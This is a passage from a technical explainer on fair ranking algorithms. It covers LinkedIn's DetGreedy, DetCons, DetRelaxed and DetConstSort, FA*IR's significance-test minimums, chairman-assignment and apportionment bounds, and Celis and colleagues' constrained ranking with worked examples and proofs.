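The running example has an exact tie at position 4. At position 1, the deadlines are 1.7 for A and 2.5 for B, so A goes first. At position 2, they are 3.3 for A and 2.5 for B, so B goes next. A takes position 3, and at position 4 both deadlines are 5. DetRelaxed picks A, which has the higher score (0.90 versus 0.84), and ends with A B A A B A. The DetCons rule does not specify how to break a tie. Picking A gives the same list as DetRelaxed, and picking B gives A B A B A A.

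### DetConstSort

DetConstSort can move candidates it has already placed, so it is not a purely greedy method. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021), which used it as a benchmark, makes this distinction between DetConstSort and algorithms that greedily pick the best candidate for each rank.

The algorithm works from a counter that rises independently of the list:

1. It raises the counter k by one at a time until at least one group's floor goes up. If several floors rise together, it handles those groups in order of their next candidate's score.
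2. It adds the group's next candidate at the first empty position and records k as that candidate's latest permitted position.
3. It swaps the newcomer with the neighbor above for as long as that neighbor has a lower score and can move down one place without passing its own latest position.

| Counter | Newcomer | Latest position | List after any swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 0.95 | 2 | 0.95 |
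| 3 | B 0.88 | 3 | 0.95, **0.88** |
| 4 | A 0.92 | 4 | 0.95, 0.92, **0.88** |
| 5 | A 0.90 | 5 | 0.95, 0.92, **0.88**, 0.90 |
| 5 | B 0.84 | 5 | 0.95, 0.92, **0.88**, 0.90, **0.84** |
| 7 | A 0.86 | 7 | 0.95, 0.92, **0.88**, 0.90, **0.84**, 0.86 |

Members of B are in bold. The only swap happens when the counter reaches 4. The 0.92 candidate arrives in third place and moves above the 0.88 candidate, who is still allowed to drop from second to third. When the 0.90 candidate arrives, the 0.88 candidate is already at the latest permitted position, so the two don't swap. The final order is A A B A B A, the same as DetGreedy's.

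Implementations of DetConstSort should follow the paper's written description rather than its pseudocode. The pseudocode numbers the list from 0 but the latest allowed positions from 1, so its test lets a candidate move down one place too far. On the running example, following the pseudocode literally swaps the candidates back into score order, which violates B's floor.

### Balanced places, unbalanced exposure

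All four algorithms meet every floor in the example, but B's share of exposure stays well below the 40% target.

| Method | Order | B's share of exposure | NDKL | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | A A A B A B | 23.8% | 0.348 | 1 |
| DetGreedy and DetConstSort | A A B A B A | 26.8% | 0.261 | 0.9993 |
| DetRelaxed (and DetCons, if A wins the tie) | A B A A B A | 30.8% | 0.167 | 0.9976 |
| DetCons, if B wins the tie | A B A B A A | 32.1% | 0.164 | 0.9967 |
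| Largest exposure deficit | A B A B A B | 42.9% | 0.165 | 0.9872 |

Only the last method uses attention weights to decide who comes next. The others count every place equally, and they round down the number of places each group is owed, which lets B's members appear late. B is entitled to 0.8 of a place after two positions, but its floor is still zero. DetGreedy and DetConstSort place B's members as late as the floors allow because A's candidates score higher. The resulting list, A A B A B A, gives B the least exposure of any six-place list that meets the floors.

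The list B A B A A B also satisfies every floor and ceiling, and it gives B 56.2% of the exposure, which is above the target. Lists that meet LinkedIn's conditions can therefore give B anything from 26.8% to 56.2%, and the scores determine where in that range the result falls. The range narrows as the list grows. If B's members always appear as late as the floors permit, they get 35.6% of the exposure on a page of 25, which is closer to the target but still below it.

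Score order and all four LinkedIn algorithms put two members of B in the top six, so MinSkew@6 is −0.182 for all five rankings and does not reflect the algorithms' improvements here.

### Why three groups are safe and four are not

Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy, DetCons and DetRelaxed are feasible with up to three groups. The argument is easiest to follow using each group's shortfall, the number of places it is entitled to by position k (its target share times k) minus the number it has.

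Suppose every floor holds up to position k and one breaks at position k + 1. A floor never rises by more than one at a time, and all three algorithms give the next place to a group that is due one. A break therefore requires at least two groups to be due position k + 1 at once. Moving down one position adds only p_g to a group's entitlement, so a group whose floor is about to overtake its count must already have a shortfall of at least 1 − p_g. For two such groups, the shortfalls add up to at least

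$$2 - (p_1 + p_2)$$

The shortfalls across all groups sum to zero, so the other groups must be ahead by the same total as the clashing groups are behind. With two groups, there are no others, so the clash is impossible. With three, the third group would have to be ahead by at least 2 − (p₁ + p₂), which equals 1 + p₃ and is more than one place. But none of these algorithms lets a group exceed its ceiling, which keeps every group less than one place ahead, so the clash is impossible with three groups too.

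With four groups, two can be ahead of their targets at once, each by less than one place. In the paper's counterexample, this causes a missed floor at position 3. The targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the best candidates in the two small groups outscore everyone else. DetGreedy gives the first place to one small group, which is then at its ceiling, so the second place goes to the other small group. At position 3, both large groups are entitled to 1.2 places, so their floors rise from zero to one. Only one of them can have the place, and the other stays below its floor until position 4.

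DetCons and DetRelaxed avoid this by looking ahead. At the start, the large groups have a deadline of 2.5 and the small groups have a deadline of 10, so each large group gets one of the first two places.

DetGreedy's problem can grow with the number of groups. Suppose five groups have targets of 19% each and five have targets of 1% each, and the small groups again have the top scorers. The small groups take the first five places. At position 6, all five large groups become due a place, but the last one doesn't get it until position 10. Geyik and colleagues count such failures with InfeasibleIndex, the number of prefixes in which at least one group is below its floor. InfeasibleIndex is four for the first ten positions in this example.

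With four or more groups, DetGreedy guarantees only that no group exceeds its ceiling, and a group may fall below its floor. A company can easily have four groups, since balancing every combination of two genders and two age bands is enough. The common description of DetGreedy as keeping every group between its floor and its ceiling is therefore misleading. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, describes the version in the open-source toolkit AIF360 this way.

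Geyik and colleagues left open whether DetCons and DetRelaxed are feasible with four or more groups, though neither violated a floor in their simulations with up to ten. An older theorem by the mathematicians Balinski and Young, about handing out parliamentary seats one at a time, settles the question. *Proportional Consistency of Apportionment Methods* (Jones, McCune and Wilson, 2023) restates it. A method keeps every state between its floor and its ceiling exactly when it gives each seat to a state that meets two conditions, and at least one state always meets both. The state must be under its ceiling, and if all of the next few seats are needed to meet upcoming floors, it must be one of the states that need them.

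The eligible group with the earliest deadline therefore qualifies too, because no other eligible group has an earlier one. DetCons and DetRelaxed always choose such a group, so they never break a floor or a ceiling, provided no group runs out of members. DetCons reproduces Balinski and Young's "quota method". *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) describes this method as giving each seat to the eligible state whose population, divided by one more than its current number of seats, is largest. This is the same as choosing the eligible state with the earliest deadline.

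### What the DetConstSort proof covers

DetConstSort is the only one of the four algorithms that Geyik and colleagues proved feasible for any number of groups. When its counter reaches k, the algorithm has added exactly the minimum number of candidates required from each group, which is the group's target share of k, rounded down. These minimums add up to at most k, so there is always an empty position at or before k for a candidate whose latest allowed position is k. Later swaps can move that candidate down, but never past k. Every group therefore meets its minimum at every position.

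This argument covers the floors but not the ceilings, because it doesn't limit how early a candidate can be placed. That makes no difference with two groups, where the two conditions coincide, but it can with three. For example, groups A, B and C might have targets of 50%, 30% and 20%, with every A outscoring every B and every B outscoring every C. DetConstSort then begins A A A B C. B meets its floor at position 4 and C meets its floor at position 5, but A takes the first three places, exceeding its ceiling of two at position 3. DetGreedy would begin A B A B C.

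DetConstSort protects each group's minimum while letting a high-scoring group take more than its share at the top, where attention is greatest. The proof also gives no guarantee about scores. The swaps tend to improve the order, but Geyik and colleagues do not show that the finished list has the highest NDCG possible under those minimums.

### FA\*IR: a minimum set by a statistical test

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), published two years before the LinkedIn paper, proposed a re-ranker with a similar structure but a much looser minimum. It divides candidates into one protected group, such as women or people with disabilities, and everyone else. At each position, FA\*IR checks whether the list has enough protected candidates. If not, it adds the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise, it adds the best remaining candidate from either group. It sets no ceiling and no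 minimum for the unprotected group.

The minimum comes from imagining a fair ranking as a series of coin tosses, in which each place goes to the protected group with probability p. If a prefix of length k has c protected candidates, it passes when

$$\sum_{j=0}^{c} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j} \;>\; \alpha$$

The left side is the probability that the tosses would produce c protected candidates or fewer. The threshold α is usually 0.1 in the paper. With p = 0.4, the chance of no protected candidate is 13.0% in the first four places and 7.8% in the first five. The test therefore requires one protected candidate by position 5, a second by position 9 and a third by position 12. LinkedIn's floors require the first, second and third by positions 3, 5 and 8.

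In the running example, score order already has members of B at positions 4 and 6, so FA\*IR changes nothing and B keeps its 23.8% of the exposure. FA\*IR changes a list only when a shortage is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas LinkedIn's floors also rule out shortages that chance often produces. If each place went to a member of B independently with probability 0.4, B would be missing from the first three places 21.6% of the time, and every such list would break LinkedIn's floor. Geyik and colleagues argue that exact proportions are easier to explain than significance tests. With exact proportions, a recruiter who knows the gender balance of a talent pool sees the same balance in the search results.

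Because FA\*IR tests every prefix, a fair list has many chances to fail, and the overall risk of rejecting it is higher than α. FA\*IR compensates by using a smaller threshold for each prefix, which makes the minimums even looser. For a list of 100 with p = 0.5, an overall risk of 10% requires a threshold of about 2.1% per prefix. If the tests were independent, the threshold would have to be about 0.1%, but neighboring prefixes share almost all their members and tend to pass or fail together.

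For some short lists, including lists of 40 with p = 0.4, Zehlike and colleagues found no threshold that gives the intended risk. The required counts are whole numbers, so a small change in the threshold either leaves them all unchanged or makes one of them jump. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) improves the search by working through the distinct tables of required counts.

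FA\*IR also comes with a guarantee about scores, which LinkedIn's algorithms lack. Zehlike and colleagues measure the harm to each candidate as a difference in scores. For a candidate left off the list, the loss is their score minus the lowest score on it, and for a candidate on the list, it is their score minus the lowest score above them. In A B A B A B, for example, the 0.86 candidate is left out while a 0.78 candidate is included, a loss of 0.08. Among lists that meet the minimums and keep each group in score order, FA\*IR minimizes the largest loss from exclusion. Among the lists that achieve this, it then minimizes the largest loss from ordering.

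Coin tosses are a poor model when the pool is small, because each candidate placed leaves fewer to choose from. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) replaces them with draws from the actual pool, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. In the running example, four of the ten candidates belong to B. Random draws would leave B out of the first four places 7.1% of the time, compared with 13.0% for coin tosses. At the 10% threshold, without the correction for repeated tests, score order still passes, but B's first member must now appear by position 4 instead of 5, and its second by position 7 instead of 9.

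## Can the top of the list match the target at every length?

With a fixed target and enough candidates in each group, some list meets every floor and every ceiling, however many groups there are. Mathematicians proved this in the 1970s while working on a puzzle about a union of states that picks a chairman from one of its states each year. At any time, the number of chairmen each state has supplied should be proportional to its weight. A schedule of chairmen corresponds to a ranked list, with states as groups, years as positions and weights as target shares.

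### The chairman assignment problem

A group's deviation at position k is the gap between the places it holds and the places it is entitled to, p_g · k. Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical View of Tijdeman's Solution of the Chairman Assignment Problem*, trace the history. In 1972 Harald Niederreiter showed that with m groups the deviation never has to exceed m − 1, and he conjectured that it never has to exceed 1. Robert Tijdeman proved the conjecture a year later, and Meijer then found the exact limit:

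$$1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}$$

With two groups, some ordering keeps each group's count within 0.5 of its target at every length. The bound is 0.75 for three groups and about 0.83 for four. The early proofs showed only that such an ordering exists. Tijdeman gave a fast way to build one in *The Chairman assignment problem* (1980).

The limit is below 1 for any number of groups, and LinkedIn's two conditions are met exactly when the deviation is below 1. If a group is entitled to 2.4 places, the only whole numbers less than 1 away are 2 and 3, its floor and ceiling. If it is entitled to exactly 2 places, the only such number is 2, which is both its floor and its ceiling.

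An example with three groups shows why the limit can't be lower in general. The target is 50% A, 25% B and 25% C for position 1, then 50% B and 50% C for position 2. Giving position 1 to B or C puts that group 0.75 of a place ahead. Giving it to A leaves B and C each entitled to 0.75 of a place after position 2, but only one of them can take that position, so the other ends up 0.75 of a place behind. The target in this example changes between positions, but some fixed targets also force deviations arbitrarily close to the limit.

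The result has been easy to miss. *Discrete Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (2009) proved a version of it from scratch, and a note added in 2010 acknowledges that Tijdeman had got there first. Factories face the same problem when one production line makes several products and the output of each should stay in proportion to demand. Li (2020), in *Webster Sequences, Apportionment Problems, and Just-In-Time Sequencing*, sets out the connection and gives a formula for the ideal position of a group's n-th member:

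$$\left\lceil \frac{n - 1/2}{p_g} \right\rceil$$

With two groups, these positions collide only in exact ties. In the running example, A gets positions 1, 3, 5 and 6 and B gets 2 and 4, so the list is A B A B A A. With three groups, the positions generally collide, and Li shows how to resolve this by moving some members of two of the groups by one position.

All the counts so far start at the top of the list. The error on the second page is the difference between the errors of two prefixes, so a recruiter who opens only that page can see a group off target by almost two places, even if every prefix is within one. *Discrete Low-Discrepancy Sequences* conjectured that some schedule keeps every group within one place of its target in every stretch of the list, wherever the stretch starts. Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, disproved this for targets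 that change from position to position.

### A place cannot be taken back

For a single list length, the floors and ceilings are easy to meet. Alexander Hamilton's method for dividing seats in the US Congress gives each state its entitlement rounded down, then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractions. Applying it separately at each length may not produce a single ranked list. *Online Proportional Apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with targets of 66.7%, 24.2% and 9.2%. Hamilton's method gives the groups 4, 1 and 1 of the top six places, but 5, 2 and 0 of the top seven. No list can satisfy both, because the smallest group's member in the top six would also be in the top seven.

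Congress found in 1881 that Alabama would lose a seat if the House grew from 299 members to 300. Balinski and Young (1977), in *Apportionment Schemes and the Quota Method*, therefore require that no state lose a seat when the total rises. A ranking always meets this requirement, because the top seven includes the top six. Their quota method, the earliest-deadline rule that DetCons reproduces, meets it and also satisfies every floor and ceiling.

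### Why the earliest deadline works

The quota method never puts a group over its ceiling, because it picks only from groups that are below their ceilings. Proving that every group also meets its floor is harder, but a simplified version of Liu and Reis's proof shows this.

Suppose the rule misses a floor at position t. Let s be the last position, up to t, that it gave to a group whose deadline was later than t. At s, every group with a deadline of t or earlier must have been at its ceiling, or the rule would have chosen it instead. Those groups therefore held at least as many places as they were entitled to by s. They also received all t − s places after s, while their combined entitlement grew by at most t − s, so together they can't be behind at t. One group's surplus can't offset another's shortage either, because each place after s went to a member who was due by t. So no floor was missed.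 If no such s exists, all t places went to members due by t, and there can be at most t of those, so again no floor was missed.

The proof holds whether deadlines are exact or rounded up to whole positions, so it also covers DetRelaxed. It still holds if the target changes with position, as long as the re-ranker is given the changes in advance and can compute the deadlines.

Tijdeman's rule applies a margin of 1/(2m − 2) both to when a group can take a position and to its deadline. A group can take a position only if it would otherwise be behind by at least the margin. Its deadline is the first position at which it would otherwise be behind by 1 minus the margin, instead of by a full place. With a margin of zero, the rule is nearly the same as the quota method.

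The margin affects small groups. With a 90/10 target, DetCons doesn't place the smaller group's first member until position 9 or 10, depending on how it breaks a tie. Tijdeman's rule places that member at position 5 or 6. In a list of ten, this raises the smaller group's share of exposure from 6.4–6.6% to 7.8–8.5%, still short of the 10% target. Balinski and Young accept that the quota method rounds large states up more often than small ones, and call this an unavoidable consequence of its principles. One of those principles is that the choice between two states should depend only on their own populations and seats, as far as the ceilings allow. Tijdeman's rule doesn't follow this principle, because its margin depends on the number of groups.

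Neither rule uses scores to choose between groups, except perhaps to break ties, but the conditions allow it. In *Quotatone Apportionment Methods*, Balinski and Young (1977) test which groups may take the next place with a deck of cards, one for each member of each group, sorted by deadline. Unless the next few places are all needed to meet deadlines, a re-ranker can choose by score among the groups under their ceiling.

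Adding this check to DetGreedy stops it from missing floors. In the earlier four-group counterexample, call the two 40% groups A and B and the two higher-scoring 10% groups C and D. C's best candidate can still take first place. A and B must then each have a member by position 3, so they fill positions 2 and 3, and D must come later. Choosing the highest-scoring permitted group each time gives C, then A and B twice each, then D at position 6, with A and B sharing the last four places. This ranking meets every floor and ceiling.

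### When future targets are unknown

Deadlines are easy to calculate within one list because the target is fixed. They are harder to calculate when a service wants to balance something across many lists, such as who appears first in each search. Searches for nurses and welders have different pools of qualified candidates, so their targets differ, and the service doesn't know in advance what the next recruiter will search for.

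Cembrano and colleagues studied this problem in October 2025, in the form of repeated elections. They proved that a method can guarantee every floor and ceiling only if there are at most three groups. One of their examples shows how four groups cause trouble:

1. In the first search, A, B, C and D are each due 25% of the first place. Suppose A gets it.
2. In the second, B, C and D are each due a third. Suppose B gets it.
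3. In the third, C and D are each due half, and only one can have it.

The other group is entitled to 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.08, places but has received none. Choosing differently in the first two searches doesn't help, because the later targets can be set in response to those choices. If the targets had been known from the start, giving the three places to C, B and D in that order would have met every condition. When the targets are known in advance, a sequence that meets every condition exists for any number of groups.

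To find how large the deviation can get, Cembrano and colleagues repeatedly have two groups compete for a place. They set the two targets so that whichever group gets the place ends up exactly one place ahead of the other, relative to their targets. With three groups, seven such rounds leave one group 63/64 of a place ahead of its target and another 127/128 behind, just inside the limit of one. With four groups, ten rounds produce a deviation of 11/8.

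For n groups, such sequences can force a deviation as close as one likes to

$$\frac{n-1}{2}$$

Always choosing the group furthest behind never does worse than this, so no other deterministic method has a better guarantee. Choosing at random doesn't raise the limit of three groups either, but with three or fewer groups it can also give each group its exact target share of every place on average. These are worst cases, built by someone who can predict the method's choices. There is no reason to expect ordinary search traffic to follow such a pattern, so typical deviations could be much smaller.

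The (n − 1)/2 limit also assumes that a group with a target of zero can't receive the place. This is realistic for searches, since a group with no qualified candidates has nobody to show. If any group could receive any place, the guarantee would be much better. *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm* (Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues, 2005) showed that greedy choice is the best possible method in that case too, and Liu and Reis give its limit as 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

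| Groups | Targets known in advance | Unknown, any group can be chosen | Unknown, groups with a zero target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.93 | 4.50 |

Each figure is the smallest deviation, measured in list positions, that a method can guarantee. Both conditions can still hold for three groups, where the figure is 1.00, because greedy choice always keeps the deviation strictly below 1.00.

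DetGreedy is also safe only up to three groups, but for a different reason. Its target is fixed, so the information needed to avoid a missed floor is available, but DetGreedy doesn't use it. Adding lookahead removes this limit, though that fix is impossible when later targets are unknown.

Picking the group with the largest deficit, counted in places, can also leave a group more than one place short of its target. Cembrano and colleagues give an example with three groups at 32.7% each and two at 1% each. After 41 positions, each large group has 13 places and each small group has one. A large group takes position 42. At position 43, the other two large groups are each entitled to just over 14 places, but only one can take the position, so the other still has 13. The quota method would have placed the small groups later.

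### Bounds for unequal attention

Floors and ceilings have no direct equivalent for exposure, because attention weights aren't whole numbers. The limits on deviation do carry over. Liu and Reis proved in November 2025 that with m groups and any positive weights, some order keeps every group's exposure deficit or surplus, at every position, within

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2m-2}\right) \cdot \max_i w_i$$

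Earlier proofs relied on each place counting as exactly one, so they did not work for weighted places. The new algorithm adapts Tijdeman's rule to measure entitlements and deadlines in exposure. For a fixed number of groups, its running time is proportional to the length of the list. With two groups, it makes the same choices as the deficit method except in ties, and the bound is again half the largest weight.

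The deficit method also has a guarantee for three or more groups. Liu and Reis note that the analysis behind the limit of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m groups extends to weights. On the standard attention curve, where the largest weight is 1, no group's exposure is off target by more than 0.83 with three groups or 1.08 with four. Looking ahead reduces these limits to 0.75 and 0.83.

These guarantees are loose for short lists. With four groups, an error of 0.83 is 25% of the total exposure in a list of six, so a group with a 25% target could get almost no exposure and still be within the bound. In a list of 100, the same error is about 4% of the total.

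## How does greedy re-ranking compare with the constrained ranking of Celis and colleagues?

Many lists can meet the same floors and ceilings, and some keep more of the original score order than others. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) posed the problem of finding the list with the highest total value among all those that respect a given set of bounds. For two disjoint groups, a greedy method solves this problem exactly and produces the same list as DetGreedy. When candidates belong to several groups at once, a greedy method can perform badly, and some versions of the problem probably have no fast exact solution method.

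### Values and bounds

The model has m candidates and n positions. A table gives the value W_ij of placing candidate i at position j. For each group g and each prefix length k, the user sets a lower bound L_g(k) and an upper bound U_g(k) on the number of members in the top k. If x_ij is 1 when candidate i holds position j and 0 otherwise, the problem is

$$\max \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_g(k) \;\le\; \sum_{j \le k}\,\sum_{i \in g} x_{ij} \;\le\; U_g(k) \;\text{ for all } g, k$$

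Each position takes one candidate, and no candidate appears twice. Without the bounds, this is the classic problem of assigning workers to jobs, which the Hungarian algorithm solves.

LinkedIn's floors and ceilings are one possible choice of bounds. A user could instead allow at most two articles from any one news source in the top ten, or set no bounds before position 5. Scores can't override the bounds, whatever they are. Celis and colleagues chose hard bounds because, under a weighted sum of score and balance, a group's much higher scores can outweigh the penalty for imbalance.

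The constrained ranking model limits how many places each group gets and has no exposure target, but its bounds can encode one. The deficit method picks groups without using scores, so the order of groups is known in advance as long as no group runs out of members. In the running example that order is A B A B A B, so group A has 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 members in the six prefixes. If those numbers are A's upper bounds, the highest-value list is the one the deficit method produces.

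Most of the theorems need two things from the table of values. A better candidate must be worth at least as much as a worse one at every position, and every candidate must be worth at least as much higher up as lower down. The table must also have the Monge property. If candidate 1 is better than candidate 2, and position j is higher than position k, then

$$W_{1j} + W_{2k} \;\ge\; W_{1k} + W_{2j}$$

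When value is score times attention weight, giving the better candidate the better position is always worth at least as much as doing the reverse. For example, candidates scoring 0.95 and 0.88 are worth 0.95 + 0.631 × 0.88 = 1.505 in that order and 0.88 + 0.631 × 0.95 = 1.479 in the opposite order.

The property can fail if readers seek out one item wherever it appears. Suppose item X is worth 10 in first place and 9 in second, while Y is worth 9 in first place and 2 in second. X is worth more than Y in either position, but putting X first gives a total of 12 and putting Y first gives 18.

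### Ceilings alone

If the groups are disjoint and there are only upper bounds, filling each position in turn with the best remaining candidate whose group is still under its upper bound produces the best list. With r groups and candidates already sorted by quality, this takes time proportional to m + nr, which is about as long as reading the input.

To see why the rule is optimal, take a list with the highest possible value and find the first position k where it differs from the greedy list. The greedy list has candidate x there and the other list has y. The ceilings allowed both, so x is at least as good as y. If x appears further down in the other list, swapping x and y doesn't lower the total value, because of the Monge property.

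The swap doesn't break a ceiling either. Counting from the top of the list to any point between the two positions, there is now one fewer member of y's group, which can't break a ceiling, and one more member of x's group. The greedy rule places x at k only if the ceiling there leaves room. There is still room further down because ceilings never decrease down the list and no other member of x's group is between the two positions, since a highest-value list keeps each group in score order. If x isn't in the other list, it can replace y. Repeating this step turns the other list into the greedy one with no loss of value.

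In the running example, a 60/40 target gives A ceilings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 at positions 1 to 6. The greedy rule first takes the 0.95 and 0.92 candidates from A. Another A would exceed the ceiling at positions 3 and 5, so the rule takes B there and takes A at positions 4 and 6. The result is A A B A B A, the same list that DetGreedy produces.

With two groups, DetGreedy and the ceilings-only rule always make the same choices, apart from ties, because one group is at its ceiling exactly when the other is due a place. DetGreedy therefore gives the highest NDCG of any two-group list that meets LinkedIn's floors, which is 0.9993 in this case.

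With four groups, a list can obey every ceiling and still miss a floor. In the earlier counterexample, groups A, B, C and D have targets of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and C and D have the top scorers. If everyone in A also outscores everyone in B, the ceilings-only rule produces a list that begins C D A A B A B. B's floor requires one member by position 3 and two by position 5, but its first two members appear at positions 5 and 7, so B is below its floor at positions 3 to 6. DetGreedy also misses floors here, but only at positions 3 and 5, because it gives a group priority once that group's floor requires another member.

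Celis and colleagues also considered splitting candidates between positions, such as placing half of a candidate first and half fourth. They proved that no split is worth more than the best ranking without splits when the groups are disjoint, the only constraints are ceilings, and the values are Monge. A standard linear-programming solver can therefore also find the optimum, although the greedy rule is faster.

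### Why floors need a different method

The swap argument fails once there are lower bounds, because moving y down the list may push y's group below its lower bound. For disjoint groups with both upper and lower bounds, Celis and colleagues instead translated the problem into minimum-cost flow, a standard way to route goods through a network at the lowest total cost.

Each group has a path with one node per position, and each candidate is one unit of flow. A unit enters at the bottom of the list, moves up and leaves the path at the candidate's final position. Each position accepts one unit. The number of units that reach node k is therefore the number of the group's members in the top k, and a ceiling on that number is a capacity limit on the edge into node k. The edge weights along each route add up to minus the candidate's value at its final position, so the routing with the lowest total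 weight gives the most valuable ranking.

To enforce a floor of L members, the algorithm attaches a bonus to the first L units on the stretch, large enough that the best routing always includes those units if any valid list exists. The number of steps is proportional to n²m log m. For 25 places, 1,000 candidates and two groups, that is on the order of six million steps, compared with about a thousand for the greedy rule with ceilings only.

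In the 2018 conference version, Celis and colleagues stated that this method works for any table of values, but the full version requires the Monge property. The narrower statement is the one to rely on, because Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fairness in Aggregation* that with arbitrary values the problem is NP-hard, even for disjoint groups with bounds on a single prefix. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm for an NP-hard problem has a running time that grows only as a power of the input size, since such an algorithm would yield similar ones for thousands of other difficult problems.

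Chakraborty and colleagues studied how to merge several rankings into one. In that problem, a candidate's best position depends on where each input ranking put them, so the values need not have the Monge property. They found an exact polynomial-time algorithm for a merged top-k list when the bounds apply only to that list as a whole. For a merged ranking of all candidates, their algorithm guarantees a total distance from the inputs of at most twice the minimum, down from three times in the previous guarantee.

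Celis and colleagues asked whether floors and ceilings together could be handled nearly as fast as ceilings alone. In July 2026, Ando and Yokoi showed in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* that greedy selection still gives an exact optimum for a large class of such bounds, meaning a ranking that changes the order of as few pairs of candidates as possible. For each prefix that has a rule, the algorithm goes through the original ranking from the top and keeps every candidate who still fits that rule. If the rules are compatible, the selected sets are nested and together define the list.

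The compatibility condition, called a flag matroid, means that for any original order, a single permitted list has the best possible set of candidates at every prescribed length. Ando and Yokoi proved that the greedy list then also has the best set at every length in between. The greedy list therefore has the highest NDCG, because NDCG is a weighted sum of the total scores of the prefixes.

Proportional bounds at regular intervals meet this condition. With a 60/40 target checked every five places, each block of five must hold exactly three members of A and two of B. The running example then begins A A A B B, which gives B 27.7% of the exposure in those five places. DetGreedy, which checks every position, begins A A B A B and gives B 30.1%. Checking less often preserves more of the score order but lets B's members fall to the bottom of each block.

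### Candidates who belong to several groups

A woman over 40 counts toward two groups if the rules cover both gender and age. Celis and colleagues write Δ (delta) for the largest number of groups that any candidate belongs to, so Δ = 1 when no groups overlap.

Greedy choice can fail once Δ reaches 2. Suppose a list of two may include at most one woman and at most one person over 40. The candidates are a woman over 40 (0.90), a younger woman (0.89), a man over 40 (0.88) and a younger man (0.50). The greedy rule picks the older woman first, which reaches both limits, so only the younger man can follow. That list scores 1.215 on the standard attention curve, while the younger woman followed by the older man would score 1.445. Without the younger man, the greedy rule could not fill the second position, even though a valid list exists.

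LinkedIn's approach avoids overlap by treating each combination, such as women over 40, as its own group. This requires a target for every combination, and the rounding errors add up. If each of two age bands of women is almost one place short, women as a whole can be almost two places short.

For exact answers with overlapping groups, Celis and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds long lists from stored results for shorter ones. They call each combination of groups a type. Two candidates of the same type affect every bound in the same way, so the better one should still go first. Only the order of the types remains to be settled:

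1. For every combination of counts, such as three older women, two younger women and four older men, the algorithm stores the value of the best valid list with those counts.
2. To fill in an entry, it tries each type in last place and adds that candidate's value there to the stored value of the list that is one shorter.
3. It rejects any combination of counts that breaks a bound.

This handles floors, ceilings and any overlap, but the number of entries grows steeply with the number of types. A page of 25 with two genders and two age bands has four types and 23,751 combinations of counts. With eight racial groups and two age bands, there are 16 types, and even a list of 20 has about 7.3 billion combinations.

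In *Optimal Fair Ranking*, Parletta and Napoli (2024) compared this algorithm with the greedy rule on real data, using proportional ceilings and no floors. One dataset had 3,251 chess players with their ratings, gender and race, and another had 4,494 images of workers in 94 occupations. For lists of 100, the greedy rule was at least 100 times faster in every comparison and about a million times faster on the full chess data. The total value of its lists was almost optimal, even with Δ = 2. With occupations as the groups, the dynamic program's table would have needed 100⁹⁴ entries, while the greedy rule finished in about 0.2 seconds.

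These results suggest that conflicts like the one in the four-candidate example seldom do much harm in practice, at least with ceilings alone. Anyone who wants exact answers should still implement the algorithm from Celis and colleagues' description, because the pseudocode that Parletta and Napoli print for the dynamic program keeps only the best single step at each position, which makes it greedy too. Their measured running times mostly grow as they would if the program filled the full table, so the program they ran probably differs from the pseudocode.

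### A fast approximation and its limits

For lists with ceilings and overlapping groups, Celis and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the input. It goes through every pairing of a candidate with a position, from the most valuable to the least, and keeps each one that breaks no ceiling and reuses no candidate or position. This can leave gaps in the list, which a second pass fills with candidates who meet the ceilings when those from the first pass are not counted. Because each pass meets the ceilings separately, the finished list has at most twice as many candidates from any group as its ceiling allows.

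The finished list is worth at least

$$\frac{1}{\Delta + 2}$$

of the best list that obeys the ceilings. Accepting one pairing can force at most Δ + 2 pairings out of the best list. One has the same candidate, one has the same position, and there is at most one for each of the candidate's groups. None of these is worth more than the accepted pairing, because the algorithm works from the most valuable down. The argument requires only that values aren't negative, so the Monge property is unnecessary here.

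The guarantee is weak for the kind of target in the running example. With Δ = 2, it ensures only a quarter of the best value. It also allows a group to reach twice its ceiling, so a 60% ceiling becomes 120% and has no effect. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that such violations effectively remove any ceiling of about half the list or more. They expect better results in practice, because the worst violations require high-value items that belong to many groups.

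The algorithm also requires that, at every position, at least n candidates belong only to groups whose ceilings rise at that position. Celis and colleagues consider this almost never a problem, because a search engine has far more pages than places to show them. However, strict proportional ceilings can violate the condition however many candidates there are. With a 60/40 target, the ceilings are 3 and 2 at both position 4 and position 5. Neither ceiling rises at position 5, so no member of A or B qualifies there. A user would have to loosen the ceilings to get the guarantee.

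Much better guarantees are unlikely, because once items can belong to three groups, even deciding whether any list meets the ceilings is NP-hard. A special case is the problem of choosing n teams of three people, from a given collection of teams, so that nobody is on two of them, which is known to be NP-hard. Each team corresponds to an item and each person to a group with a ceiling of one, so a valid list of n items is a set of n teams with nobody in common.

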